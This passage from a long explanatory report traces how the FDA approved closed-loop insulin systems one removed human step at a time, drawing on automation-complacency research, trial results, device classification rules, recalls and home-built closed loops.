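However, automation can make people worse at taking over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. The operator then gets less practice at running the process by hand and has to watch a system in which very little happens. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't sustain this attention for more than about half an hour. Better automation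 makes emergencies rarer, so the operator needs more training to handle them. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure until it is too late to correct, the same concern the FDA raised about hidden deterioration 40 years later.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The fallback was a crew of trained professionals who were awake and in their seats. They stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

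Experimental evidence suggests that some skills last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most of their ability to control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments remained, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The colonoscopy study described earlier may be another case of lost skill.

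If insulin users are like the pilots, they will remember how to inject but may struggle to decide how much. Someone whose loop fails after three years has to count carbohydrates, recall their correction factor and estimate their active insulin. The background rate stored in the pump may also be three years old. Insulin users usually have more time than a flight crew and can phone a clinic, unless the loop fails while they are asleep.

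The FDA recommends training in which users experience automation failures and their own complacency, so that they recognise both later. That is probably useful, but a test soon after training could overestimate how well users will cope years later. Regular practice would be a better remedy, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in each shift. If an insulin user practised manual control one day a month and lost the 10-point gain in time in range from the six-month trial mentioned earlier on that day, they would spend about 2.4 fewer hours a month in range. Many people might accept this, but it would be hard to justify for a child or someone prone to severe lows.

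### Why most closed-loop trials are about glucose

Most of the experience with removing the human step from medical treatment comes from diabetes. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) classified 8,532 AI trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026. Only 184, about 2%, tested systems that could change a treatment without requiring a person to review each decision. Of these, 125 (68%) were about glucose control and 10 were about anaesthesia or sedation. Most of the rest were about breathing support, blood pressure drugs or nerve stimulation.

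The exact share is uncertain. Language models did most of the sorting, and elsewhere the paper reports about 130 glucose trials but mentions only three semi-autonomous systems in endocrinology, the specialty that includes diabetes. The count measures research activity, not how many patients use such systems or how safe they are.

Rokach attributes the concentration to decades of work on control methods, an established FDA route and a well-defined target that a sensor can measure continuously. The target may matter most, because it gives the controller prompt feedback on each dose. Few software agents have a comparable target. Anaesthesia does have usable signals, and one registered trial compares experienced anaesthesiologists with a system that doses a sedative during surgical abortions. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and no doctor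 helps decide the dose from moment to moment. If it fails, a doctor may have only minutes to take over.

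## How the artificial pancreas was approved, one human step at a time

By the 1970s, hospitals could use a machine called the Biostator, which automatically measured glucose in the blood and infused insulin or sugar through a vein. It was bulky and sat at the bedside, with staff nearby. A device that someone could wear to bed at home took about 40 more years, and the FDA allowed it in stages, each of which removed another task from the user.

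### Simulated patients in place of animals

In the United States, researchers need the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption, to test an unapproved high-risk device on people. Before applying to test an insulin controller, they normally had to experiment on animals. In January 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA-Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for those experiments.

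*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes how the simulator works. It has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). One unit of insulin covers 4.6 grams of carbohydrate in one virtual adult and 21.1 grams in another, so a mealtime dose that suits the first would be more than four times what the second needs. A small animal study could easily miss that a controller fails at one end of that range. The simulator also models the delays, calibration errors and noise of three commercial sensors, and how insulin from two commercial pumps reaches the blood.

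In April 2008, the FDA permitted a closed-loop trial in people based solely on simulated tests. Kovatchev and colleagues cautioned that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in the body, and that simulation comes before clinical trials but can't replace them. For example, their virtual patients responded to insulin the same way all day, because nobody had good enough data on how the response changes over the day.

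*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulated trials in general don't reproduce dosing errors or patients who don't follow their treatment. So the simulator got controllers into human trials sooner, but the FDA still wanted to see each new kind of automation work in people.

### A plan for the later stages

The FDA wrote down its expectations before it had approved any of these devices. A draft of June 2011 covered pumps that stop insulin when glucose is low. BioSpace's *FDA Issued New Guidelines for Diabetes Device* describes two later types of system included in a second draft that December. A treat-to-range system would change the dose only when glucose neared a low or high threshold, while a treat-to-target system would aim for a set level all the time. The FDA expected the treat-to-target system to be fully automatic, except that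 the user would calibrate the sensor.

The FDA combined the drafts in *The Content of Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) and Premarket Approval (PMA) Applications* (2012), which covers systems used by one patient at home. The agency recommended that trials move in steps from close supervision to ordinary life, so that faults would first appear while a doctor was in the building.

In a June 2011 article cited by Medtech Insight's *Regulatory News In Brief*, diabetes researchers complained that the FDA was holding back the artificial pancreas. They had a point, because Medtronic had been selling a pump with automatic suspension in Europe since 2009.

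### Stopping insulin

The American version was the MiniMed 530G, which the FDA approved in September 2013 for people aged 16 and over. If the sensor reading falls to a preset threshold, the pump sounds an alarm, and if the user doesn't respond, it stops delivering insulin for up to two hours. Medtronic (2013) called it the first system in the United States that could do this. It is at level six of the ten-level scale of automation, where the machine acts unless someone vetoes the action. The user no longer had to wake up and switch off the pump, which a sleeping person with low glucose may be unable to do.

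*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports the main home trial, ASPIRE In-Home. The trial randomly assigned 247 people who had frequent lows at night to use the same kind of pump and sensor with or without automatic suspension. Over three months, the suspension group had 1.5 night-time lows a week and the control group had 2.2. A combined measure of the lows' depth and duration was 37.5% smaller with suspension. Four people in the control group had a severe low, in which they needed someone else's help, and nobody in the suspension group did.

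HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, barely changed in either group, even though stopping insulin can raise glucose. Nobody developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin.

The device was in class III, and the FDA required further study of it as a condition of approval. According to beudamed's *P120010 S032*, a copy of an FDA database entry, the agency approved a protocol for that study in September 2014, a year after it approved the device.

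### Adding background insulin

The next step was to let the device increase insulin as well as reduce it. FDA's *MINIMED 530G SYSTEM* (2013) classifies the device as one that temporarily suspends or reduces insulin, while FDA's *MiniMed 670G System* (2016) classifies its successor as one that increases or reduces insulin to reach a target. Users of the 670G no longer had to adjust background insulin day or night, but they still counted carbohydrates, started the mealtime dose and calibrated the sensor with finger-prick tests.

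*Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which 124 people aged 14 to 75 used the system for three months, after two weeks of ordinary pump use. The share of time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 66.7% to 72.2%, and the share below 70 fell from 5.9% to 3.3%. Nobody had a severe low or ketoacidosis. But the trial had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra attention trial participants get.

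The FDA gave the application priority in July 2016 and approved it on 28 September. The agency limited the device to people aged 14 and over, and warned that it was unsafe for children under seven and for anyone who needs less than eight units of insulin a day. For someone on so little insulin, a small dosing error is a large share of the daily dose. The FDA also required a study of the device in ordinary use.

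The system's own limits were strict. After delivering insulin at its maximum rate for four hours, or at its minimum for two and a half, it prompted the user to do a finger-prick test. If the user didn't provide one, it switched to a fixed background rate and after 90 minutes left automatic mode. These limits make sense as protection against a faulty sensor or blocked tubing, but they also gave the user new tasks.

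### A sensor reading good enough to dose from

Until 2016, glucose sensors in the United States were officially for showing trends and sounding alarms. Users were supposed to confirm the reading with a finger-prick test before taking insulin. Regulators call this adjunctive use. In non-adjunctive use, the person doses from the sensor reading alone.

In December 2016, the FDA approved non-adjunctive use of the Dexcom G5, so people no longer had to take a second measurement before dosing. Removing this human step was unusual because it gave the sensor no new power to act, and the person still decided on the dose and injected it. The second measurement can catch a sensor error, such as the false reading of 180 mg/dL in the earlier example.

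The FDA relied largely on evidence of accuracy, including two studies in which 130 adults and children wore the sensor for a week while researchers compared its readings with other glucose measurements. In July, the agency had convened an outside panel, which voted 8 to 2 that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA summaries record no such panel for the 530G or the 670G, so a change in how people could use a sensor reading got more public debate than the 670G, the first machine to add insulin by itself.

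*REPLACE-BG* (Aleppo, Ruedy and colleagues, 2017), the best trial of the practice, appeared shortly after the decision. It randomly assigned 226 adults to dose from an earlier Dexcom sensor alone or to confirm its readings with a meter. After six months, time in range was 63% without confirmation and 65% with it, and neither figure had changed since the start of the trial. However, the trial excluded people with a recent history of severe lows, who are most at risk from a false reading.

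After approval, users still had to calibrate the G5 twice a day and were supposed to use a meter if their symptoms didn't match the reading. Many had been dosing from their sensors for years, so the FDA was partly approving an existing practice.

In September 2016, the FDA let the 670G dose from its sensor every five minutes, even though people who wore that sensor were still supposed to prick a finger before dosing by hand. The controller changes background insulin by small amounts and takes another reading before the next change, while a person may inject seven units at once based on one reading. The size of the action therefore matters as well as the accuracy of the sensor.

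### Correction doses and rough meal sizes

A correction dose brings down glucose that is already high, and with the 670G the user had to start it. Tandem's Control-IQ, which the FDA authorised on 13 December 2019, was the first hybrid closed loop that could also give correction doses automatically, according to Citeline's *Tandem Wins FDA Clearance On First Stand-Alone Glycemic Controller*.

If Control-IQ predicts that glucose will be above 180 mg/dL in half an hour, it works out the dose needed to reach 110 and gives 60% of it, at most once an hour. For the person in the first section, whose glucose falls by 45 mg/dL per unit, a forecast of 245 would lead to:

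dose = 0.6 × (245 − 110) ÷ 45 = 1.8 units

The full dose would be 3 units. Withholding 1.2 units allows for error in the forecast, and an hour later the controller can measure the effect of the first dose.

The evidence for this system came from a six-month trial in the International Diabetes Closed Loop (iDCL) programme. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports that 112 people were assigned to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor that they managed themselves. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after the tubing under the skin failed.

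The FDA put Control-IQ in class II through the De Novo route and set special controls that later controllers of the same type must also meet.

The iLet, from Beta Bionics, removed the step of counting carbohydrates. ACP's *Bionic pancreas cleared for patients with type 1 diabetes* (2023) reports that the FDA announced the device's clearance on 19 May 2023 for people aged six and over. To start it, the user enters only their body weight. According to the FDA, the system needs no other dosing settings, and at mealtimes the user just describes the carbohydrate in the meal as small, medium or large. The algorithm learns from the results how much insulin each size needs.

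This also prevents some large mistakes, because nobody can type 160 grams instead of 60 when there are only three meal sizes. But the iLet's user has less control. They can't tell the pump to give an extra correction dose, even if they have a good reason.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) compared 219 people using the iLet with 107 who continued their usual care, which for about a third was another automated system. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with glucose below 54 mg/dL. Severe lows were more frequent with the iLet, at 17.7 per 100 person-years against 10.8, but the difference could easily be chance because the rates are based on only about ten events against three.

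### The meal announcement in 2026

Most US decisions in 2025 and 2026 extended existing kinds of automation to more people or smaller hardware. Close Concerns' *Tandem's Control-IQ+ receives CE-Mark for T2D as well as T1D during pregnancy* (2026) lists clearances of Control-IQ+ for type 2 diabetes in February 2025 and for pregnancy in April 2026, the first US clearance for pregnancy. In October 2026, the FDA cleared Sequel's twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Isaacs reports that time in range rose from 57% to 73% in twiist's 13-week trial of 307 adults, with no severe lows.

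MiniMed, Medtronic's former diabetes business, got clearance for two pumps, the Flex and the Fit. Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Smartphone-Controlled Insulin Pump for Children, Adults With Diabetes* (2026) describes the Flex as about half the size of the previous model. In November, MiniMed (2026) announced clearance of the Fit, its first pump without external tubing.

In December 2025, the FDA cleared DBLG2, an algorithm from the French company Diabeloop, with labelling that tells patients to announce their meals. The next month, Diabeloop (2026) announced that DBLG2 was the first algorithm on both sides of the Atlantic for which meal announcements were "no longer mandatory". In March, the company updated the announcement to match the FDA-cleared use more precisely. The new version tells patients to announce their meals and warns against treating the company's data as a reason to stop.

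The software was the same in January and March. If its user eats without announcing the meal, DBLG2 detects the rise in glucose and gives correction doses, as other recent systems do. The meal announcement is therefore a weaker human step than an injection, because the system still delivers insulin if the person skips it. In Europe, users of an earlier Diabeloop system already made no meal announcements on about 9% of days. The FDA's clearance determines whether the company may sell the product for use without announcements, and whether it has to show that such use is good enough.

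Diabeloop's own figures suggest a moderate loss of glucose control without announcements. Time in range was 3 to 6 percentage points lower, or roughly 45 to 85 minutes a day, and low blood sugar did not increase. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial, and it had 49 adolescents. Diabeloop acknowledges that some people did considerably worse than the average.

Europe has gone further: in January 2026, CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced that a notified body had approved an algorithm for use without carbohydrate counting or mealtime doses. The company, which grew out of research at the University of Cambridge, calls it CamAPS Liberty. It is an optional mode in an existing app, and DISN UK's *CamAPS Liberty®* (2026) presents it as a way to pause carbohydrate counting and mealtime dosing when daily life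 is demanding. CamDiab planned a pilot before a wider release, and availability varies by country.

The announcement included no glucose results. In *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*, Close Concerns asks what evidence supports the mode, what would return a user to manual control and what happens if something fails. The performance standard in the Breakthrough T1D roadmap would help to answer the first question. A system must keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than 70% of the time to reach the second-highest grade, and more than 90% of the time to reach the highest. Isaacs adds that trials must enrol representative groups, so that a company can't qualify by testing highly engaged volunteers on low-carbohydrate diets.

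The newest trials, such as the MiniMed Vivera study described earlier, are still small. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three days counting carbohydrates, three days giving rough meal sizes and three days not announcing meals at all. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three modes, but nine days at a camp can't show much about how well each mode would work over a year at home.

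People with type 2 diabetes may be easier to treat without announcements, because many still make some insulin of their own. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a planned 26-week randomised trial of 244 of them. RTTNews' *Insulet Presents Positive Pivotal Trial Data For Omnipod 6 And FLC* reports that in June Insulet released a feasibility study of a full closed loop for type 2 diabetes.

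The table puts the US decisions in order. "Control" means a limit or requirement that came with the new permission.

| Decision | Task removed from the user | Main trial or study | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 530G, 2013 | Stopping the pump during a low | 247 people, randomised, 3 months | Two-hour limit on each stop, further study after approval |
| MiniMed 670G, September 2016 | Adjusting background insulin | 124 people, no control group, 3 months | Delivery limits, exits to manual mode, limits on who could use it, further study |
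| Dexcom G5, December 2016 | Confirming a reading before dosing | 130 people, accuracy over a week | Two calibrations a day, a meter if symptoms and reading disagree |
| Control-IQ, 2019 | Starting many correction doses | 168 people, randomised, 6 months | 60% of the full correction, at most once an hour, special controls |
| iLet, 2023 | Counting carbohydrates and choosing dose settings | 326 people, randomised, 13 weeks | Special controls, rough meal announcement still needed |
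| DBLG2, 2025 | None on the label | 49 adolescents without announcements, using an earlier version | Label tells users to announce meals |

### From withholding insulin to giving it

The order of these decisions suggests that a machine should first be allowed to act in the direction where its mistakes do less harm. Suppose a pump delivers one unit of background insulin an hour, and its user's blood glucose is 110 mg/dL. If the pump wrongly stops for two hours, the user misses 2 units and may drift up to about 200 mg/dL, which is unpleasant. If it wrongly adds 2 units, the same calculation puts the user at 20 mg/dL, which could be fatal.

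The MiniMed pumps and Control-IQ fit this rule well. The MiniMed 530G could only withhold insulin, the 670G could also add it in small amounts, and Control-IQ, which came later, could give larger doses at once. The FDA seems to have intended something like this, since it wrote its draft guidance on suspending insulin before its draft on fuller automation.

But the companies didn't follow the FDA's stages closely. The 670G went straight to treat-to-target. Control-IQ came three years later but is closer to the earlier treat-to-range idea, because it doesn't change background insulin while forecast glucose is between about 112 and 160 mg/dL. The G5 doesn't fit the rule, because the FDA removed a check without letting a machine do anything new.

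Withholding insulin is also safer only for a while. Someone whose pump stayed off all night could develop ketoacidosis, so the 530G resumed delivery after two hours. The rule therefore needs a time limit as well as a direction. It would also be hard to apply to a treatment where too little is as dangerous as too much.

### How much evidence came before each step

The FDA had human data before every decision in the table, and the evidence for one stage often helped with the next. By 2019, for example, Control-IQ's developers could build on years of experience with automatic changes to background insulin. But the quality of the evidence didn't rise steadily. The 670G was a bigger step than the 530G, yet its study had no control group, while the 530G had a randomised home trial.

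None of these trials was large enough to measure rare harms well. The 670G trial covered 12,389 patient-days, or about 34 years of use, without a severe low. When researchers see no events, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the amount of observation:

3 ÷ 34 years ≈ 0.09 a year, or 9 severe lows per 100 person-years

That is close to the 10.8 per 100 person-years in the iLet trial's usual-care group. The 670G result was therefore good news but compatible with a fairly ordinary rate of severe lows. Lowering the limit to 1 per 100 person-years would take 300 person-years of use without an event, or 1,200 people for three months. This is a strong argument for the studies after approval, but it also means the first large test of each step took place among paying customers.

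Devices that did more did not always face stricter regulation. The 530G, which could only stop insulin, was in class III, while Control-IQ and its successors do much more and are in class II. DBLG2 is in class II in the United States but class III in Europe. The FDA's position is reasonable if its experience with the first devices let it write good requirements for later ones. A tier based only on the number of human steps left could not reflect that experience.

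### Whether removing a step lowered risk

In most of the trials, people did better with more automation. Suspending insulin reduced low blood glucose, and Control-IQ and the iLet improved average glucose control. The gains may be larger in type 2 diabetes. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automated delivery increased time in the target glucose range by about 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day, compared with conventional treatment.

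Even a full closed loop can work better than conventional treatment in people who are hard to treat. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis, whose kidneys no longer clear insulin normally. Their glucose was in range 52.8% of the time with a full closed loop and 37.7% with conventional treatment. They also spent slightly less time below 70 mg/dL with the closed loop.

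These comparisons are with people who dose insulin in the usual way, so they show that the machine is better at a job most people find hard. But when researchers kept the machine and removed only the meal announcement, time in range usually fell, as in the Vivera and Diabeloop studies. Handing the calculation to the machine tends to help, but the machine still tends to do better when the user tells it about meals. For someone exhausted by counting carbohydrates, skipping the announcement may well be worth the lost time in range.

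The 670G succeeded in its trial but disappointed many of its users. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people who had started on it. After a year, 26 of them (33%) had stopped using automatic mode, and 16 of those cited sensor problems. Alarms and calibration were major complaints. Among 92 children and young adults studied by Berget and colleagues (2020), use of automatic mode fell from about 66% of the time in the first month to 51% in the sixth.

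In the approval trial, participants used automatic mode about 87% of the time and gained 5.5 percentage points of time in range. If the benefit is proportional to use, people who use it 51% of the time would gain only about 3 points. This rough estimate suggests that users lose a good part of the benefit because of the demands the system places on them.

The demands came largely from the safeguards. Because nobody was checking each dose, the 670G repeatedly prompted users for finger-prick tests to confirm that its sensor was accurate, sometimes in the middle of the night. Each request was sensible by itself, but together they drove some people back to manual dosing, which protected them less than a device that required slightly fewer tests would have. A regulator that judges a safeguard only by what it does while the device is in use will overlook its effect on people who stop using the device.

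Better sensors solved much of the problem. The Dexcom G6 in the Control-IQ trial needed no routine calibration, and participants kept the closed loop on for a median of 90% of the time. Breton and Kovatchev (2021) later found similar use among 9,010 customers, whose time in range rose from about 64% to 74%. But they counted only people who had used the system for a year, which excluded anyone who gave up sooner.

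Some of the remaining danger comes when the automation is off. In the dialysis trial, the one severe episode of low blood sugar during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm wasn't running.

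## Interchangeable parts, and users who closed the loop themselves

Medtronic made the sensor, the pump and the algorithm of the MiniMed 670G, and the FDA approved them together as one class III system. In 2018 and 2019, the agency created separate class II categories for the sensor, the pump and the controller so that users could combine parts from different companies. By then, some patients had been combining parts for years without anyone's permission.

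### A rule for each part

US law automatically puts a new type of device in class III, whatever its risk, until the FDA reclassifies it, so the class partly reflects how new a device is. Older glucose sensors were also in class III, according to T1D Exchange, a US diabetes organisation. The FDA can move a type of device to class II once it knows enough to write special controls that make the device reasonably safe and effective. It did this for these three parts by granting De Novo requests from Dexcom and Tandem, and published the resulting rules in 2022.

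| Part | Rule | First device | Date of decision | Main thing the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 21 CFR 862.1355 | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 | Readings close to a laboratory blood test |
| Pump | 21 CFR 880.5730 | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 2019 | Accurate delivery and detection of blockages |
| Controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 | Tandem Control-IQ | December 2019 | Good results in people like the intended users |

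The sensor rule is the most exact. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets the share of readings in adults that must fall close to the true value:

| Sensor reading | Within 15% | Within 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% (within 15 mg/dL) | More than 98% (within 40 mg/dL) |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% | More than 99% |

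Across the whole range, more than 87% of readings must be within 20%. The maker has to show each figure with 95% confidence, so a study that comes out only slightly above a limit will usually fail.

In the earlier example, a sensor read 180 when the person's glucose was 100, an error of 80%. Under the rule, fewer than 1% of readings between 70 and 180 may be off by more than 40%. A sensor that takes 288 readings a day could still pass with two such errors daily. The study must contain no reading above 180 when the person's true glucose was below 70, and none below 70 when it was above 180. The rule also limits how often a sensor may show glucose rising when it is falling fast, which matters because many controllers dose partly by the trend.

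These limits apply to readings pooled across a whole study. The maker must show consistent accuracy over the sensor's life, but none of the limits restricts how long one sensor may stay wrong. A controller therefore still needs its own protection against a stuck reading.

Under the pump rule, FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), the maker sets its own accuracy specification instead of meeting such pass marks. The maker tests the pump at different temperatures, pressures and delivery rates, and publishes the results in the labelling. If the pump loses contact with the controller, it must keep treatment safe, for instance by returning to a pre-programmed rate.

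The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data from realistic use, and the agency can require more data after sale to look for rare harms. The controller may take readings only from a sensor cleared under the sensor rule and send dosing commands only to a pump cleared under the pump rule, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. It must also handle lost signals. The Omnipod 5 controller, for example, gives no more than the pre-programmed background insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to a clearance summary republished by Innolitics.

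All three rules require secure data transmission. Pumps and controllers must also authenticate the devices they connect to, so that a stranger's phone can't trigger a dose.

### Changes approved in advance

Interchangeable parts would be of little use if a controller's maker had to apply again for every new sensor or pump. To reduce this problem, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results count as a pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, explains that the company can then make the listed changes without a new submission, but must apply again if a change isn't in the plan or fails its tests. For example, a controller's maker might list support for a new sensor, but would need a new review if it later wanted to drop the meal announcement.

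Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. For AI software, the current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the version finalized in December 2024. FDA also published draft guidance for all devices in 2024, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version of that draft among the year's priorities.

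An early example came in January 2023, when the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an iPhone app that controls insulin pumps. The FDA reviewed Tidepool's procedure for connecting a pump, with the tests and pass marks set in advance, and the clearance documents don't name a specific pump. Tidepool could then add any cleared pump that passed the tests, but couldn't distribute the app until at least one pump had passed.

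### Lighter review of more capable machines

The FDA put the MiniMed 530G, which could only stop insulin, in class III, but later put controllers that also add insulin in class II. In February 2026, it also cleared Medtronic's SmartGuard predictive low-glucose software, which only withholds insulin, in class II, according to the clearance letter on Innolitics (2026).

Experience with the first devices probably let the FDA write a list of tests for the main dangers. A company making a later controller doesn't have to establish from scratch what a controller should do when the signal drops. Not all the requirements got easier. The sensor's accuracy limits are binding, while much of what the FDA asks of closed-loop devices in general is only recommended.

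The same degree of autonomy can therefore deserve close study when it is new but only a standard checklist ten years later. The checklist is based on past experience, though, so it may not cover a new kind of fault.

### Faults between the parts

Separate parts can also make it harder to find out who is at fault. If someone has a severe episode of low blood sugar, the sensor may have read too high, the controller may have miscalculated, the pump may have delivered too much, or a message between them may have gone wrong. The FDA's pump rule lists harm from being unable to find the source of a dosing error.

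Its main answer is logging. The controller must record each command it sends and each confirmation it gets back, and the pump must record each command it receives and all the insulin it delivers. If the controller sent a command for one unit and the pump received that command but delivered two, the pump is at fault. If the pump received a command for two, the message changed on the way. But investigators can't use these logs to detect a false reading that looks normal without another measurement, such as a finger-prick test.

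The controller's maker must also have a plan, worked out with the makers of the connected devices, for who reports injuries, handles complaints and investigates faults. The sensor rule places no such duty on the sensor's maker.

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low for long periods. It knew of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. A closed loop that gets a falsely low reading withholds insulin. Several companies' pumps work with the Libre 3 Plus, so a fault in one shared part can affect many systems. This fault was fairly easy to assign because it lay inside one part, and Abbott traced it to a single production line.

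Tandem's 2024 recall of an iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump is closer to the feared case. The app kept crashing and the phone's operating system kept restarting it. The repeated Bluetooth connections drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down and stop delivering insulin. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. Tests of the pump alone would not have found this fault. But Tandem made both the app and the pump, so it had most of the evidence and a clear duty to act. If different companies had made them, finding the fault could well have taken longer.

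Neither recall shows how common such faults are. Zhou and colleagues warn that the FDA's public databases contain too little information to establish the root causes of adverse events. The worry about divided responsibility is reasonable, but the risk is largely unmeasured.

### Closed loops built at home

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that linked an older insulin pump to a glucose sensor. They made the code public in 2015, according to The Hospitalist (2022), a year before the FDA approved the 670G. Their project became known as OpenAPS. Other volunteers wrote Loop for iPhones and AndroidAPS for Android phones. By 2022, thousands of people worldwide were using such systems.

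The pump's maker had designed it to wait for its user to choose a dose. The new software instead sent the pump commands by radio every few minutes. The pump had not changed, but the human step was gone, and no regulator had reviewed the combination.

Some older Medtronic pumps accepted these commands because their security was weak. In June 2019, the FDA warned that a stranger nearby could use the same weakness to change someone's insulin delivery. Secure pairing protects against this but also makes it harder for users to connect software the maker hasn't approved.

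The FDA had already warned patients and doctors in May 2019 against diabetes devices it had not authorised, including home-built dosing systems. It had received a report of a patient who used an authorised sensor with an unauthorised program that converted its signal into glucose values, and an unauthorised dosing system. No single company had tested these parts together. As in the stuck-sensor problem, the glucose values were repeatedly too high, and the dosing system responded with an overdose that needed medical treatment.

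One overdose shows that the danger is real but not how often it occurs. The best evidence on benefits is the CREATE trial from New Zealand, published as *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). Medical Xpress' *Automated insulin delivery ups time in target glucose range* (2022) reports that the trial randomly assigned 44 people to an open-source system and 53 to an ordinary pump with a sensor. About half were children. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) reports that after 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. Those changes differ by about 13 percentage points, or three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, and two people left the open-source group because of connection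 problems.

CREATE shows that the software can work well. But researchers supported the participants, so the trial is weaker evidence about people who assemble a system alone. Its control group also didn't use a commercial closed loop. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, followed 558 people who started Loop by themselves or with the community's instructions. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. A small UK comparison in *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* found a time in range of 78.5% among 30 users of home-built systems and 68.2% among 38 users of the 670G. But people who build their own medical device are an unusual group. In the wider study that included Lum's participants, 85% of new Loop users had at least a bachelor's degree, and 71% had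 household incomes of $100,000 or more.

James, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas Implantables*, are more critical of home-built systems. They think the main problem is that nobody is accountable for documenting the code, controlling versions and collecting evidence, rather than that the code is open. The patient becomes the manufacturer, while the doctor remains responsible for the patient's health without controlling the software. This seems right, though they go too far in listing home-built systems as having no clinical trials, since CREATE was such a trial. They describe British advice that doctors should support these patients without taking responsibility for the technology.

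### Tidepool Loop and its successor

Tidepool, a US non-profit, set out to become the accountable maker that home-built Loop lacked. It applied to the FDA with data from people using home-built Loop, most of whom had just started, and received clearance after 767 days.

The study behind the application began with 872 people, but only 175 (20%) matched the product's intended users. To match, participants had to be at least six years old, use one of two insulins and keep their settings within Tidepool's limits at least 90% of the time. One of those limits prevents glucose targets below 87 mg/dL. The cleared product was therefore a more restricted version of what most participants had been using.

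Among the 175, time in range rose from 62% to 70%. Their rate of severe lows fell from 192 per 100 person-years in the three months before they started Loop to 42.3 afterward. But there was no control group, and people who start a new treatment after a bad period often improve anyway. The rate was also still well above those in the trials of commercial systems. Tidepool pointed out that those trials often excluded people with recent severe lows, and that its own study asked about lows every week.

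Tidepool Loop also kept a human step that Control-IQ had removed. Tidepool Loop adjusts background insulin by itself but only recommends correction doses, which the user must confirm.

The FDA was still unsure how the product would perform in a broader population, and planned to order a study after sales began. Sales had not begun by March 2024, when the agency cleared DEKA Loop, a version of the same algorithm that runs on a pump from the engineering company DEKA. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how DEKA compared the two versions on about a million simulated days. The two versions gave equivalent results on 99.76% of the days, and DEKA attributed the rest to small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers.

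This is strong evidence that the copy matches the original, but it doesn't show how well the original works in patients. The FDA acknowledged that the same uncertainty applied to DEKA Loop, and again planned to order a study after the device went on sale. A series of devices can thus be cleared, each on the basis of an earlier one, without adding to the original clinical evidence.

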